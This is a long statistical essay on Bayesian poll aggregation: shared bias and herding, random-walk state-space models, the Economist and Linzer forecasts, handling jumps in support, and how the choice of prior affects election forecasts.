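The table compares this error with the one an analyst would get by treating the full 3.5 points as independent. It also gives the probability that a party averaging 52% of the two-party vote in the polls is ahead, assuming a flat prior on support.

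| Polls | Error with shared bias | Probability of a lead | Error if independent | Probability of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 72% | 3.5 | 72% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 77% | 1.6 | 90% |
| 20 | 2.6 | 78% | 0.8 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 79% | 0.4 | over 99.9% |

The first four additional polls reduce the error by 0.8 points, and the next 15 by less than 0.2. No number of polls can reduce it below 2.5 points. Even an unlimited number of polls provides only as much information as 1 + s²/b² polls with unrelated errors, which here is 1.96.

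KOALA's correlation of 0.5 produces nearly the same limit, since it counts any number of 2,000-person polls as at most 4,000 respondents. But KOALA applies the limit to sampling error alone. For a party at 40%, a sample of 4,000 has a standard error of 0.8 points, while Selb and colleagues found an average absolute bias of 3.2 points for the Christian Democrats. KOALA is therefore right to discount additional polls, but its discount is far too small for this party.

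The formula also treats each poll's house effect as independent, which is wrong when a few companies publish most of the polls. If k companies publish equal numbers of polls and their house effects have a standard deviation of h, the error becomes √(b² + h²/k + s²/m), where s now excludes house effects. More polls from the same companies reduce only s²/m. Polls from a new company also reduce h²/k, if its house effect is unrelated to the others.

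### More polls, therefore more certainty

The intuition that a large number of polls makes a result nearly certain rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Each poll equals latent support plus an error.
2. In the election at hand, the errors have an average of zero.
3. The errors are independent of one another.
4. So the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of polls.
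5. So enough polls make latent support practically certain.

Premise 1 is true by definition, and the conclusions follow if the other two premises hold. Over many elections, the errors of American polls have centred on zero, which makes premise 2 easy to believe. But an aggregator estimates a single election, and polling errors in 2012 do not cancel errors in the opposite direction in 2024.

Premise 2 holds if we treat the bias as random, with a mean of zero before the election, but premise 3 then fails because all the polls share the same bias. With the values above, the correlation between the errors of any two polls is b²/(b² + s²), or 0.51. The average has the same error whether we treat the bias as fixed or random.

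A better defence of the argument is that companies use different methods, so their biases should partly cancel. The part that cancels is a house effect, and the argument works for that part. But it is unclear how much the methods differ, and in the United States they seem to be converging. A Pew analysis, cited by Rothschild (2026) in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, found that nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 used party affiliation or past vote for weighting. *Electoral predictors of polling errors* (2023), which covers 9,298 polls of US Senate elections from 1990 to 2022, finds a trend towards smaller but more uniform errors, which leaves less to gain from averaging polls.

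More polls do help estimate changes in support. If the shared bias stays constant during a campaign, it cancels when the analyst subtracts last month's average from this month's. Twenty polls a month can then show quite precisely that a party has gained 2 points, even though its level of support remains uncertain by more than 2 points.

### Herding

Polls can also agree because of herding. A company with an unusual result may hold it back, or choose a turnout model that brings it closer to other polls. This makes the company's published figures more accurate on average, because other companies' polls contain information. But it makes the average of all the polls less accurate, and the closer agreement between polls hides this loss of accuracy.

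Suppose that ten companies poll one after another, and that their own results have independent errors of 2.45 points each and no shared bias. If every company publishes its own result, the average of the ten has an error of 0.77 points. Now suppose that every company after the first instead publishes the midpoint between its own result and the average of the polls already published. The error of the final average rises to 1.02 points, because the first few polls influence all the later ones. The published figures also lie closer together, so an analyst who estimates the error from their scatter, as if they were independent, would typically get about 0.40 points, when the true error is two and a half times as large.

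This problem affects any model that estimates the variance of polls from their spread. Such a model treats agreement as precision, so its posterior narrows when it should widen. A model that takes the variance from sample sizes avoids that mistake but still counts each poll as new information. Neither model can recover the results that the companies obtained before adjusting them.

AAPOR's task force looked for herding in the 2024 polls because they were so similar. In battleground states with at least five presidential polls in the last two weeks, the standard deviation of the lead within a state was 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Simple random samples of 1,000 people in a close race would give about 3.2. The task force compared each poll with the average of other polls released in the seven days before it and in the seven days after. If a company copied other polls,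 its results should be closer to the earlier polls, which it could see, than to the later ones. Only one company's results were significantly closer to the earlier polls.

This is good evidence against simple copying, but copying is hard to detect with this test when opinion is stable, because the averages before and after a poll are nearly the same. The test would also miss a company that adjusts its results towards a tie or towards the last election.

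AAPOR considers similar methods the more likely explanation, and an experiment supports this. Its task force applied the same weights to the raw data from 59 samples. In the samples with usable firm weights, the error on the lead before weighting averaged 8.6 points in the Democrats' favour, with a standard deviation of 7.6. Weighting on demographics and on the 2020 vote, where the data recorded it, reduced these figures to 3.4 and 4.1. Common weights can therefore produce much of the agreement between polls without any copying. The remaining error still clearly favoured the Democrats.

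As with the German polls, an aggregator should discount the sample sizes if companies copy each other, but not if weighting has actually reduced the independent error s. Their agreement isn't evidence about b in either case. Political Wire's *The Polls Have Been Unusually Similar* (2026) reported that, before the 2026 midterms, the *Washington Post* found less variation between polls than expected in 13 of 27 races and suggested similar weighting as one possible reason. In one of those 13, the Texas Senate race, the polls missed the lead by about 9 points.

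## Polls taken on different dates

KOALA's 14-day window is easy to apply, but a poll loses half or all of its influence overnight when it reaches 15 days old. Most Bayesian aggregators instead use a state-space model, which has one equation for the polls and another for how support changes between polls.

Let θₜ be latent support on day t. If company j polls on that day, its result is

yᵢ = θₜ + hⱼ + eᵢ,  eᵢ ~ N(0, sᵢ²)

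where hⱼ is again the house effect, sᵢ is the standard error of the poll, and N(0, sᵢ²) means a normal distribution with mean zero and variance sᵢ². This is the observation equation, here without the shared bias b. The second equation is a random walk:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + uₜ,  uₜ ~ N(0, ω²)

In the model, support today is yesterday's support plus a random step of typical size ω. This random walk has no momentum, so even after a week of gains, the best guess for tomorrow's support is today's level. Jackman used this model for the 2004 Australian election, and *Bayesian Aggregation*, on the blog Mark the Ballot, describes much the same model for the 2028 election.

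The steps are independent, so their variances add, and after k days the walk has a standard deviation of ω√k. If ω is 0.25 points, the standard deviation after 100 days is 2.5 points. The 3-point drift in the earlier forecast for party A would correspond to an ω of 0.3 points with 100 days to go.

### What the step size does to old polls

A poll taken k days ago measures today's support with variance s² + kω², where s² is the poll's sampling variance and ω is the daily step. For example, a poll of 1,000 people with a party near 50% has a sampling variance of 2.5 (in squared percentage points). With a daily step of 0.25 points, the variance after 30 days is 2.5 + 30 × 0.0625 ≈ 4.4, the same as for a new poll of 571 people. The old poll is equivalent to a new poll of 893 people if the step is 0.1 points, and to one of 250 people if the step is 0.5 points.

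When there are many polls, newer ones also reduce the weight given to older ones. The table shows an example in which a polling company with no house effect interviews 1,000 people every day for a long time.

| Daily step (points) | Typical drift in 100 days | Weight of today's poll | Weight of a poll halves every | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 6% | 11 days | 0.4 |
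| 0.25 | 2.5 | 15% | 4.4 days | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 27% | 2.2 days | 0.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 46% | 1.1 days | 1.1 |

With a step of 0.25 points, the halving time rises to about 12 days when there is one poll a week instead of one a day. The model therefore gives older polls more weight when polls are scarce, rather than using a fixed window.

An analyst can fix ω or estimate it. Free Range Stats' *State-space modelling of the Australian 2007 federal election* (2017) first fixes ω at 0.25 points, a value borrowed from someone else's rough model of the 2016 American election, and later estimates it along with everything else. The polls contain information about ω because support has probably moved if one company's results change by more than sampling error can explain.

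But the extra variation could also be noise. A model that allows only for sampling error will treat other errors as real movement, make ω too large and give old polls too little weight. Reducing the sample sizes is also risky. Linzer (2013), in *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States*, kept the reported sizes although he knew that they overstated the polls' precision. He argued that reducing them would make support look too stable and forecasts of election day even more overconfident. A separate term for non-sampling noise is a cleaner solution, though the model still has to divide the variation between noise and movement.

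### Jackman's path through the 2004 campaign

Jackman had 66 polls for the 114 days from 18 June to election day on 9 October, and dated each one to the middle of its interviewing period. His model has more unknowns (the daily levels of support, five company biases and the step size ω) than polls. It can still estimate them because neighbouring days must have similar values, so each poll also helps estimate support on the days before and after it. His priors were loose, allowing support on the first day to be anywhere between 40% and 60%, and ω anywhere between 0 and 1 point.

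The estimated path varies much less than the polls. The Coalition stood at 50.6% on 29 August, the day of the election announcement, with a 95% interval from 48.2% to 52.6%. It peaked at 52.8% on 16 September, shortly after the leaders' debate, and ended at 52.7%. The interval for the peak runs from 51.0% to 54.5%, so there may have been no peak. The evidence that the Coalition gained support over the whole campaign is stronger, with a probability of 97.7%. The parties' official campaign launches made no visible difference. The Coalition's first-preference share rose more, from a low of 42.3% in mid-August to 46.7% at the election.

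In the second-last week, Jackman's 95% intervals were at most 3.5 points wide. A pollster would have needed to interview about 3,000 people every day to match that. The intervals shrink towards zero in the last days, but only because Jackman included the election result in the model.

Using the election result also narrows the intervals for earlier days. An analyst in early October, without that result, would have had to add uncertainty about the polls' shared bias. With the 2.5 points used above for American polls, this would have widened the interval from 3.5 points to about 10.

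### Keeping several shares positive

A random walk on percentages causes trouble when there are several parties. Independent steps would break the rule that shares add up to 100%, and a party at 2% could drift below zero. Stoetzer, Neunhoeffer and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting Elections in Multiparty Systems*, avoid both problems with a log-ratio transformation. They divide each party's share by the share of one reference party and take the logarithm:

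zⱼ = log(θⱼ / θₖ),  j = 1, …, k − 1

The k shares become k − 1 numbers that can take any value, and the random walk runs on those. To return to shares, the model computes

θⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (1 + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ₋₁))

and gives the reference party whatever remains. Exponentials are always positive, so every share is too.

Suppose that three parties have 40%, 35% and 25%, and that the third is the reference. The transformed values are log(40/25) = 0.470 and log(35/25) = 0.336. If the first value rises by 0.1 and the second does not change, the shares become 42.4%, 33.6% and 24.0%. The first party's gain comes from the other two in proportion to their size. A step of 0.1 would add about half a point to a party at 5%, so the same step moves small parties by fewer points than large ones.

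Real voters do not switch in such neat proportions, so Stoetzer and colleagues allow the steps of different parties to be correlated and estimate the correlations from the polls. They add house effects on the same scale and use the multinomial likelihood. With only two parties, the transformation is the logit, log(θ/(1 − θ)), which the American models use.

### Walking backwards from election day

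Written forwards, the walk starts on the first day of polling and fans out towards the election. Linzer and Stoetzer and colleagues write it backwards:

θₜ = θₜ₊₁ + uₜ

In a backward walk, the prior is for the last day, T, which an analyst may know something about in advance. Forecasters have long predicted elections from fundamentals, meaning predictors other than current polls, such as economic growth or past results. An analyst can use such a prediction as the prior for θ_T and then update it with the polls.

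A normal step has the same distribution in either direction. A forward walk with a flat prior on the first day would therefore give the same posterior as the backward walk if the analyst entered the prediction as one more poll, held on election day. The backward form just makes it easier to see where the outside information enters.

To see how polls take over, ignore the transformation and suppose that the fundamentals predict 54% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The combined polls put current support at 50% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and stay there throughout. The daily step is 0.25 points. With k days left, the polls predict the result with variance 1 + k × 0.0625, against 9 for the fundamentals. The weight of the polls is

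9 / (9 + 1 + k × 0.0625)

| Days left | Variance of the polls as a prediction | Weight of the polls | Forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10.4 | 46% | 52.1% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 55% | 51.8% | 2.0 |
| 60 | 4.8 | 65% | 51.4% | 1.8 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 76% | 51.0% | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 86% | 50.6% | 1.1 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 90% | 50.4% | 0.9 |

The forecast falls by 1.7 points even though the polls don't change. The variances determine the weights. A larger step shifts weight from the polls to the fundamentals, so doubling it to 0.5 points would cut the polls' weight at 100 days from 55% to 26%.

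The example also leaves out shared bias. A bias with a standard deviation of 2.5 points adds 6.25 to the variance of the polls, the same as 100 days of drift. The variance from drift falls to zero as the election approaches, but the variance from bias remains, so the polls would have a weight of only 55% even on election day.

### Two applications

Linzer applied the backward walk to 50 American states at once, using polls from the 2008 campaign. For state s on day t,

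logit(θₛₜ) = βₛₜ + δₜ

where βₛₜ is specific to the state and δₜ is a national component that moves every state together. Both follow backward random walks. The fundamentals supply the prior for β on election day, when δ is zero by definition. The national component lets a state with few polls borrow from the others. Indiana had only six between May and August.

Two months before the election, Barack Obama was polling below what the fundamentals predicted in most states, so δ was negative. Because δ has to return to zero, the model projected that he would recover. In Indiana, the fundamentals prediction was 5.5 points too low. His polls there were already slightly above it, and the forecast moved away from the fundamentals and towards the eventual result.

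The 90% interval for Florida narrowed from ±3.5 points two months before the election to ±2.6 one month before and ±0.9 on election day. The average error across states fell from 2.6 points, using the fundamentals alone, to 1.4 points, and it fell most in the last six weeks.

Linzer's model includes neither house effects nor a shared bias. He considered estimating house effects impractical because half of the more than 150 polling organisations published only one or two polls, and he expected the organisations' errors to cancel. The model's intervals can therefore keep shrinking as polls accumulate. Its final interval for Florida was ±0.9 points, which is less than the average bias of 1.2 points that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues later estimated for presidential races.

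Stoetzer and colleagues forecast the 2017 German election from 148 days to 2 days ahead. Early forecasts stayed close to the fundamentals, and later ones followed the polls. Between 116 and 36 days before the vote, the model's forecasts for the Christian Democrats were closer to the result than monthly poll averages were, because the fundamentals pulled them in the right direction. Its forecasts for the Social Democrats were further from the result than the averages, because the model adjusted slowly to the collapse in their support. A model that responds slowly to temporary swings also responds slowly to lasting ones, because it cannot distinguish between them early on.

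### The Economist's models of 2020 and 2024

The magazine *The Economist* extended Linzer's approach for the American presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, describe the first version, and Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2026), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, give equations for both. The number of Democratic supporters in a poll has a binomial distribution, the two-party case of the multinomial. For a poll in state s on day t, the probability πᵢ that a respondent supports the Democrat is

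logit(πᵢ) = μₛₜ + eₛ + aᵢ + εᵢ

- μₛₜ is latent support on the logit scale. It follows a backward walk from a prior based on fundamentals.
- eₛ is a bias common to all polls in the state. These biases have a prior mean of zero and are correlated across states, so together they play the part of the shared bias b.
- aᵢ collects the effects of the polling company, the interview mode and the population surveyed (for example likely voters or all adults).
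- εᵢ is noise beyond sampling error.

For a national poll, the model replaces μₛₜ + eₛ with a weighted average over the states.

In 2020, aᵢ also contained a bias that varied over time. A candidate's supporters may be less willing to answer surveys after a bad week for the candidate. Polls that weight by party or past vote largely correct for this, while other polls show a swing that never happened. The model compares the two groups of polls and attributes the difference to a bias that fades. *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the US Presidential Election*, which appeared that October, sets each day's expected bias to about 70% of the previous day's value. About half of a shock to the bias therefore disappears in two days, whereas a step in the random walk is permanent.

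Han and colleagues write that this term applies to the polls that adjust for party. Heidemanns and colleagues write that it applies to the polls that don't, which makes more sense because the unadjusted polls have the problem.

The 2024 version dropped the time-varying bias and added a term for partisan sponsors. The term raises the expected Democratic share by η on the logit scale if Democrats paid for the poll, lowers it by η if Republicans did, and is zero for other polls. The prior allows only positive values of η, so the model assumes that partisan polls favor the sponsor's party and estimates by how much. It also assumes that this bias is the same size for both parties.

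In these models, states' forecasts move together, and those of similar states do so more closely. Han and colleagues tested the effect by adding an invented poll to the 2016 data, for each state in turn. The poll had 800 respondents, was dated 60 days before the election, and differed from the model's forecast by 5 points. When the polled state resembled many others, the poll shifted that state's forecast more and also had a wider effect on other states' forecasts. The researchers consider this undesirable, since one noisy poll can move many states' forecasts because of the prior rather than the data.

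The team also used judgement to set the size of the daily step. Andrew Gelman, who worked on both versions, explains in Statistical Modeling's *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) that the value had to be large enough to allow plausible changes over half a year, but small enough for early polls to be informative. In a comment there, he puts the uncertainty about the national polling bias at roughly 2.5 points, even on election day.

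In July 2024 FiveThirtyEight gave each party a 50% chance of winning the presidency, while *The Economist* gave the Republicans 75%. FiveThirtyEight had estimated how much opinion moves from polls going back to 1948, which included periods when large swings were more common. In Statistical Modeling's *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024), Gelman attributes much of the disagreement to this assumption about swings. Allowing larger swings widened FiveThirtyEight's forecast and gave more weight to its fundamentals, which favoured the Democrats.

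### Computing the posterior

If every distribution is normal and the analyst knows the variances and house effects, the Kalman filter gives the exact answer. Each day, it adds the variance of one daily step to the variance of the previous estimate, then averages in any new poll, weighting by precision. Suppose yesterday's estimate was 50% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Adding the daily variance raises the standard deviation to 0.65 points. If a new poll of 1,000 people shows 53%, the weighted average is 50.4%, and the standard deviation falls back to 0.6 points. A second pass, backwards through the calendar, uses later polls to improve the estimates for earlier days.

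When the step sizes and house effects are unknown, or the likelihood is binomial, the whole posterior usually has no exact formula. Analysts then use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through the possible values of all the parameters and, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The values it visits serve as draws from the posterior. Successive draws are similar, so the chain has to be long. Jackman used Gibbs sampling, which updates parameters in turn while holding the others fixed. He ran 26 million iterations, discarded the first million and kept every thousandth of the rest, which left 25,000 draws.

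Newer software such as Stan uses the slope of the posterior to take longer and better-aimed steps. Jackman's model of the 2007 election, with more than 1,000 parameters, would have taken general-purpose software several days to fit in 2009. Free Range Stats fitted a close copy in Stan in about ten minutes. The *Economist* model has about 14,000 parameters and normally has to be rerun after any change to a prior. Han and colleagues reduce this computation by reweighting existing draws in small stages and running new MCMC steps only when too few draws carry most of the weight.

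### When support jumps

A random walk with small steps assumes that support changes little from one day to the next. A change of party leader can violate this assumption. In August 2018 Scott Morrison replaced Malcolm Turnbull as Australian prime minister, and Mark the Ballot estimated in *Estimating the discontinuity* (2019) that the change lowered the Coalition's two-party vote by 3 points in a day. For a random walk with a daily standard deviation of 0.25 points, that is a movement of 12 standard deviations. A model without a jump would still follow the polls down, but with one poll a week it would take about 12 days to show half the drop. Once later polls were added, it would also show support falling before the change of leader, because it smooths both forwards and backwards in time.

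Estimating ω from such data does not solve the problem. One large jump inflates the step for every other day, and the path becomes too nervous. The usual repair is to add a separate term γ on the day of the event:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + γ + uₜ

With a wide prior on γ, the polls before and after the event determine the size of the jump. Jackman lists this as an option in his later lecture slides, and Mark the Ballot (2018) allowed for jumps at two earlier changes of prime minister. A plain moving average cannot include such a term, as Mark the Ballot (2018) pointed out a few days after Turnbull's removal.

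The estimate of γ can be sensitive to the data and the model. When Kevin Rudd replaced Julia Gillard in June 2013, Mark the Ballot (2013) used a single text-message poll to estimate the effect at 4.7 points, and presented the figure as a test. Even with years of data, the estimate depends on the rest of the model. Bonham (2019) compared reconstructions of support between the 2016 and 2019 elections. A model tied to both election results found a larger drop under Morrison than the otherwise similar model by Jackman and Mansillo.

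Another remedy is to start a new series after the event. Poll Bludger's *BludgerTrack* (2015) did this when the Liberals changed leader in 2015, and for a while it had only six polls, too few to estimate a trend. Starting a new series is close to giving γ an unlimited prior variance, except that it also discards the old polls' information about house effects. Ignoring the event amounts to setting γ to zero.

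Shortly before Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 American presidential election, Gelman recommended keeping the old polls but adding an error term for the unknown effect of a new candidate. Including more old polls does not reduce this error, because they all share it. If its standard deviation is 2 points, the old polls together can never provide more information than a new poll of 625 people. He also advised changing the fundamentals, because the Democrats would still be the governing party but would no longer have a sitting president on the ballot.

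All these corrections require the analyst to know that something has happened, but a forecast also has to allow for events that have not happened yet. In January 2025 the Canadian Liberals were about 25 points behind the Conservatives, according to Moran's *Polls tighten as Canadians head to the polls*. Justin Trudeau then resigned, Mark Carney succeeded him, and Donald Trump threatened tariffs. By mid-March the parties were level, according to the BBC's *A stunning reversal of fortunes in Canada's historic election* (2025).

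If half of that change was a Liberal gain, the party rose by 12.5 points in about 70 days. A walk with a daily step of 0.25 points has a standard deviation of 2.1 points over 70 days, so the rise would have been a six-standard-deviation event under the model. Its estimates of current support would have lagged by days or weeks, and its January forecast would have given the Liberals practically no chance of catching up. With a step of 0.75 points, the rise would have been unusual, at two standard deviations, but early forecasts in a quiet campaign would be far too vague. Steps from a heavy-tailed distribution, which are usually small and occasionally very large, are a better compromise, though the analyst then has to judge how often large shifts occur from a handful of past upheavals.

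## The prior over the result and how far it matters

Forecasters mostly choose among three kinds of prior. A nearly flat prior spreads probability over almost all possible results. A last-election prior is centred on the parties' previous shares, and a fundamentals prior is centred on a prediction from a statistical model of past elections.

### Flat priors

KOALA uses a nearly flat prior, with α = 1/2 for every party, so the forecaster's own opinions have little influence on the result. That suits a nowcast, which readers want as a summary of the polls.

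A flat prior is also an assumption, and often an implausible one. In a two-party race it gives an 80% probability that the winner takes more than 60% of the vote. American presidential candidates have won more than 60% only twice since 1945, in 1964 and 1972. With eight parties, the flat Dirichlet prior (α = 1) gives each party a mean of 12.5% and only a 3% probability of exceeding 40%. If the analyst splits "others" into two categories, every party's prior mean falls to 11.1%, even though there is no new information. A prior that is flat for the share is also not flat for its logit. *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (Jones, Trangucci and Chen, 2020) points out that there is no universal "non-informative" prior.

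These oddities hardly matter when there are thousands of respondents and sampling error is the only problem. The main drawback of a flat prior is that it does nothing to counter bias shared by the polls, so the posterior stays centred on the poll average even if that average implies an unprecedented result.

### The last election and the fundamentals

The previous election result is official, covers every party that stood and requires no choice of predictors. The analyst only has to decide how wide the prior should be, and can use past changes between elections as a guide. The weakness is that elections often bring large swings, which a fundamentals model tries to predict.

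Douglas Hibbs's "bread and peace" model, for example, predicts American presidential votes from growth in real disposable income per person and American military deaths in foreign conflicts. Its errors for the 14 elections from 1952 to 2004 had a standard deviation of 2.1 points (Lock and Gelman, 2010, *Bayesian Combination of State Polls and Election Forecasts*). Those errors are impressively small for a model with two predictors and no polls, but Hibbs estimated it from past elections, so it will probably do worse on new ones.

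Stoetzer, Neunhoeffer and colleagues, in *Online Appendix Forecasting Elections in Multi-Party Systems*, compare two priors for the 2017 German election. The full fundamentals model uses each party's previous share, its average in polls taken 230 to 200 days before the election, and whether it holds the chancellorship. The simpler version uses only the previous share. The table gives the root mean square error across parties, in points.

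| | Full fundamentals | Previous share only |
|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| With polls, 148 days before | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| 92 days before | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 36 days before | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 8 days before | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 days before | 1.9 | 2.0 |

This election shows that the choice of prior can matter for months and then have almost no effect in the last week, but one election can't establish which prior is better in general. The fundamentals here also include early polls, so if the polling industry has the same bias in winter and in September, the prior and the later polls will err in the same direction, while the model treats their errors as independent.

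Informative priors are often criticised for building the forecaster's opinion into the result. The objection has some force, because there are few elections to learn from and many plausible predictors, which leaves forecasters to rely partly on judgement. In 2024 Nate Silver criticised how FiveThirtyEight's model treated incumbency, and Gelman agreed on Statistical Modeling that the team should look at it carefully, since incumbency might even be a handicap for an unpopular president. Gelman and his colleagues made a similarly reasonable judgement when they revised the fundamentals in *The Economist*'s 2024 forecast because, as he explained on Statistical Modeling, the economy predicts votes less well in a polarized electorate.

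The usual defence of an informative prior is that a flat prior is an assumption too. I think a better one is that forecasters can test an informative prior against past elections and publish it, so that readers can substitute their own. This justifies a prior only if its width reflects how badly such predictions have failed on new elections, which rules out a narrow prior that happened to fit the old ones.

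### How strong a prior is

The strength of a Dirichlet prior is the sum of its α's, in respondents. For a normal prior, the analyst states a standard deviation, τ. To convert this into respondents, the analyst finds the size r of a random sample whose standard error is τ:

r = p(1 − p) / τ²

A prior at 48% with a standard deviation of 4 points carries as much information as r = 0.48 × 0.52 / 0.04² = 156 respondents. If the polls have an effective sample size of n, their weight in the posterior mean is n/(n + r).

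The Dirichlet distribution has a single strength for all parties. If that strength is equivalent to about 156 respondents, the standard deviation is 4 points for a party at 48% and 1.7 points for a party at 5%. An analyst who is sure about the large parties but unsure about a small one needs a different distribution, such as a normal distribution on log-ratios.

### The same prior with two poll errors

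Suppose that the prior for a party's share of the two-party vote is 48% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the polls average 52%. The analyst allows for shared bias and gives the poll average a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The weight of the polls is then

(1/2.5²) / (1/2.5² + 1/4²) = 0.16 / 0.2225 = 72%

and the posterior mean is 0.72 × 52% + 0.28 × 48% = 50.9%.

How much the prior counts depends on the assumed poll error. A second analyst with the same prior and the same polls ignores shared bias and treats the errors of the 20 polls as independent. The standard deviation of the poll average then falls to 0.8 points, the weight of the polls rises to 96%, and the posterior mean rises to 51.8%. The prior is equivalent to 156 respondents for both analysts, but the polls are equivalent to about 400 for the first and 3,900 for the second.

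The table repeats the calculation for other priors. The figure after "±" is a standard deviation in points.

| Prior | Estimate, polls ± 2.5 | Probability of a lead | Estimate, polls ± 0.8 | Probability of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 52.0% | 79% | 52.0% | 99.4% |
| 48% ± 4 | 50.9% | 66% | 51.8% | 99.1% |
| 48% ± 2 | 49.6% | 39% | 51.4% | 97.4% |
| 54% ± 4 | 52.6% | 89% | 52.1% | 99.6% |

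The second analyst could truthfully report that the forecast barely depends on the prior, but this is only because the model assumes too little error in the polls. With a realistic poll error, the choice of prior moves the probability of a lead from 39% to 89%.

Silver also complained that FiveThirtyEight used the fundamentals as a strong prior. He prefers a weak one that a forecaster should be "pretty eager to discard" once there are enough polls, as Statistical Modeling quotes him. Gelman saw little disagreement in principle. Bayes' rule reduces the weight of the prior as polls accumulate, but bias shared by the polls limits the reduction. If that bias has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a prior with a standard deviation of 4 points keeps a weight of at least 28%, however many polls there are.

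### States relative to the nation

A prior can also be strong for one part of the result and weak for another. Lock and Gelman split each American state's vote into the national vote and the state's position relative to it. If a candidate wins 52% nationally and 55% in a state, the relative position is +3 points.

Relative positions are steadier than national levels because many influences on elections act on the whole country. A recession or a popular candidate moves most states in the same direction, and subtracting the national vote removes this common movement. The remaining differences between states depend on slower changes, such as migration or a regional shift in party loyalties. Since 1976, the correlation of state results between consecutive elections has ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. It was only 0.11 between 1972 and 1976, so relative positions can also change sharply. Lock and Gelman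 start their data in 1976, so their prior does not reflect that change.

For the 2008 election, they centred each state's prior on its relative position in 2004, with an adjustment for candidates' home states. They based the prior's width on the seven changes between elections from 1976 to 2004. Because seven changes give a noisy estimate for a single state, they pulled each state's standard deviation towards a common value, which narrowed the range from 1.2–7.3 points to 2.9–5.5 points. For the national vote, they used Hibbs's prediction of 53.75% for Barack Obama.

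The polls came from SurveyUSA, which interviewed nearly 600 people in each state in February 2008. To find out how well such early polls predict a result, Lock and Gelman compared old polls with the election results and subtracted the sampling variance. For each additional month before the election, the remaining variance grew by 8 squared points for the national vote but by 2 for the states' relative positions. The first figure comes from Gallup polls since 1952 and the second from two campaigns, 2000 and 2004, so the comparison is rough.

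| | Standard deviation of February polls | Standard deviation of prior | Weight of February polls | Weight of the same polls in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National vote | 8.6 | 2.1 | 6% | 35% |
| State's relative position | 4.5 to 4.7 | 2.9 to 5.5 | about 40% | about 90% |

Hibbs's prediction carries as much weight as about 560 respondents, while the 27,000 interviews from February carry as much as only 34. The polls had Obama at 51.4%, and the posterior mean was 53.6%. To forecast a state, the model adds the state's estimated position relative to the nation to this national figure. A state that was 3 points more Democratic than the nation in 2004 and 1 point more in the February poll has an estimated relative position of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 points, so its forecast is 55.8%.

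Obama won 53.7% of the two-party vote, and Lock and Gelman attribute the closeness of their national forecast to luck. The state forecasts are better evidence for the method. Their root mean square error was 3.1 points, compared with 2.5 for FiveThirtyEight, which used polls up to the election. The 95% intervals contained the result in 49 of 50 states.

Obama won the Electoral College in 99.9% of their simulated elections, which looks too high. Their posterior for the national vote gives him about a 96% chance of winning the popular vote. For both figures to be right, he would have had to win the Electoral College in nearly every simulation in which he lost the popular vote. The simulation probably understated the uncertainty in the national vote.

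### When the prior and the polls disagree

When the prior and the polls are both normal, the width of the posterior does not depend on how far apart their means are. With the same prior of 48% ± 4 but polls at 62% ± 2.5, the posterior mean is 58.1% and its standard deviation is 2.1 points, the same as with polls at 52%. The posterior is therefore narrow around a value that neither source supports very well.

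A simple check is to divide the gap between the polls and the prior by its standard deviation, √(4² + 2.5²) = 4.7 points. Polls at 52% are 0.8 standard deviations from the prior, which is unremarkable, but polls at 62% are 3 away, which suggests that the prior, the polls or the assumed widths are wrong.

Expressing a prior's strength as a number of respondents is also misleading here. Jones and colleagues note that a prior far from the data can move the estimate by more than any plausible sample of that size would. In this example, the prior has the same effect as adding 156 people of whom 48% support the party, when support in the polls is 62%. A random sample of 156 people would almost never show support that low. Jones and colleagues therefore propose a measure that depends on the observed data, based on how many more observations an analyst with a baseline prior would need to reach a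 similar posterior. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior–likelihood discordance* (2014) found that when the data contradict a prior, its measured size tends to shrink as data accumulate.

A prior with heavier tails has less influence on the estimate when the polls are far from the prior's centre. If a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same centre and scale replaces the normal prior, the estimate stays at 50.9% when the polls are at 52%, but rises from 58.1% to 60.2% when they are at 62%.

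A heavy-tailed prior gives way to the polls when the two conflict strongly, which helps only if the prior is wrong. It would have helped in Germany in 2017, where the fundamentals put the Social Democrats at 30.1% and the party won 20.5%. Stoetzer and colleagues report a 95% interval of 21.7% to 37.6% at 148 days before the election. It would have done harm in the United States in 2016, when the fundamentals pointed to a tight race and the polls had Clinton well ahead, because polls in several swing states turned out to have understated Trump's support. An analyst who distrusts the polls more than the prior can instead give the heavy tails to the polls' shared bias, so that a large conflict pulls the estimate towards the prior.

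In a model with many states, the correlations between states also affect the forecast when the polls and the fundamentals disagree. *The Economist*'s model combines correlations based on demographic similarity, which get a weight of 3/4, with a uniform correlation between all states. Han and colleagues call this weight a heuristic choice. It controls how easily the polls can move the forecast above the fundamentals in every state at once, so it is as much a part of the forecaster's opinion as the predicted vote is.

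### A party with no past results

A last-election prior contains no information about a party that did not stand. The analyst cannot enter its previous share of zero in a Dirichlet prior, because every α has to be positive, and a very small α pulls the party's estimate towards zero. Suppose a prior worth 155 respondents gives a new party 1%, and polls with a combined effective sample size of 400 put it at 15%. The posterior mean is (60 + 1.55) / 555, or 11.1%, which is almost 4 points below the polls because the prior treats a new party as a very small one.

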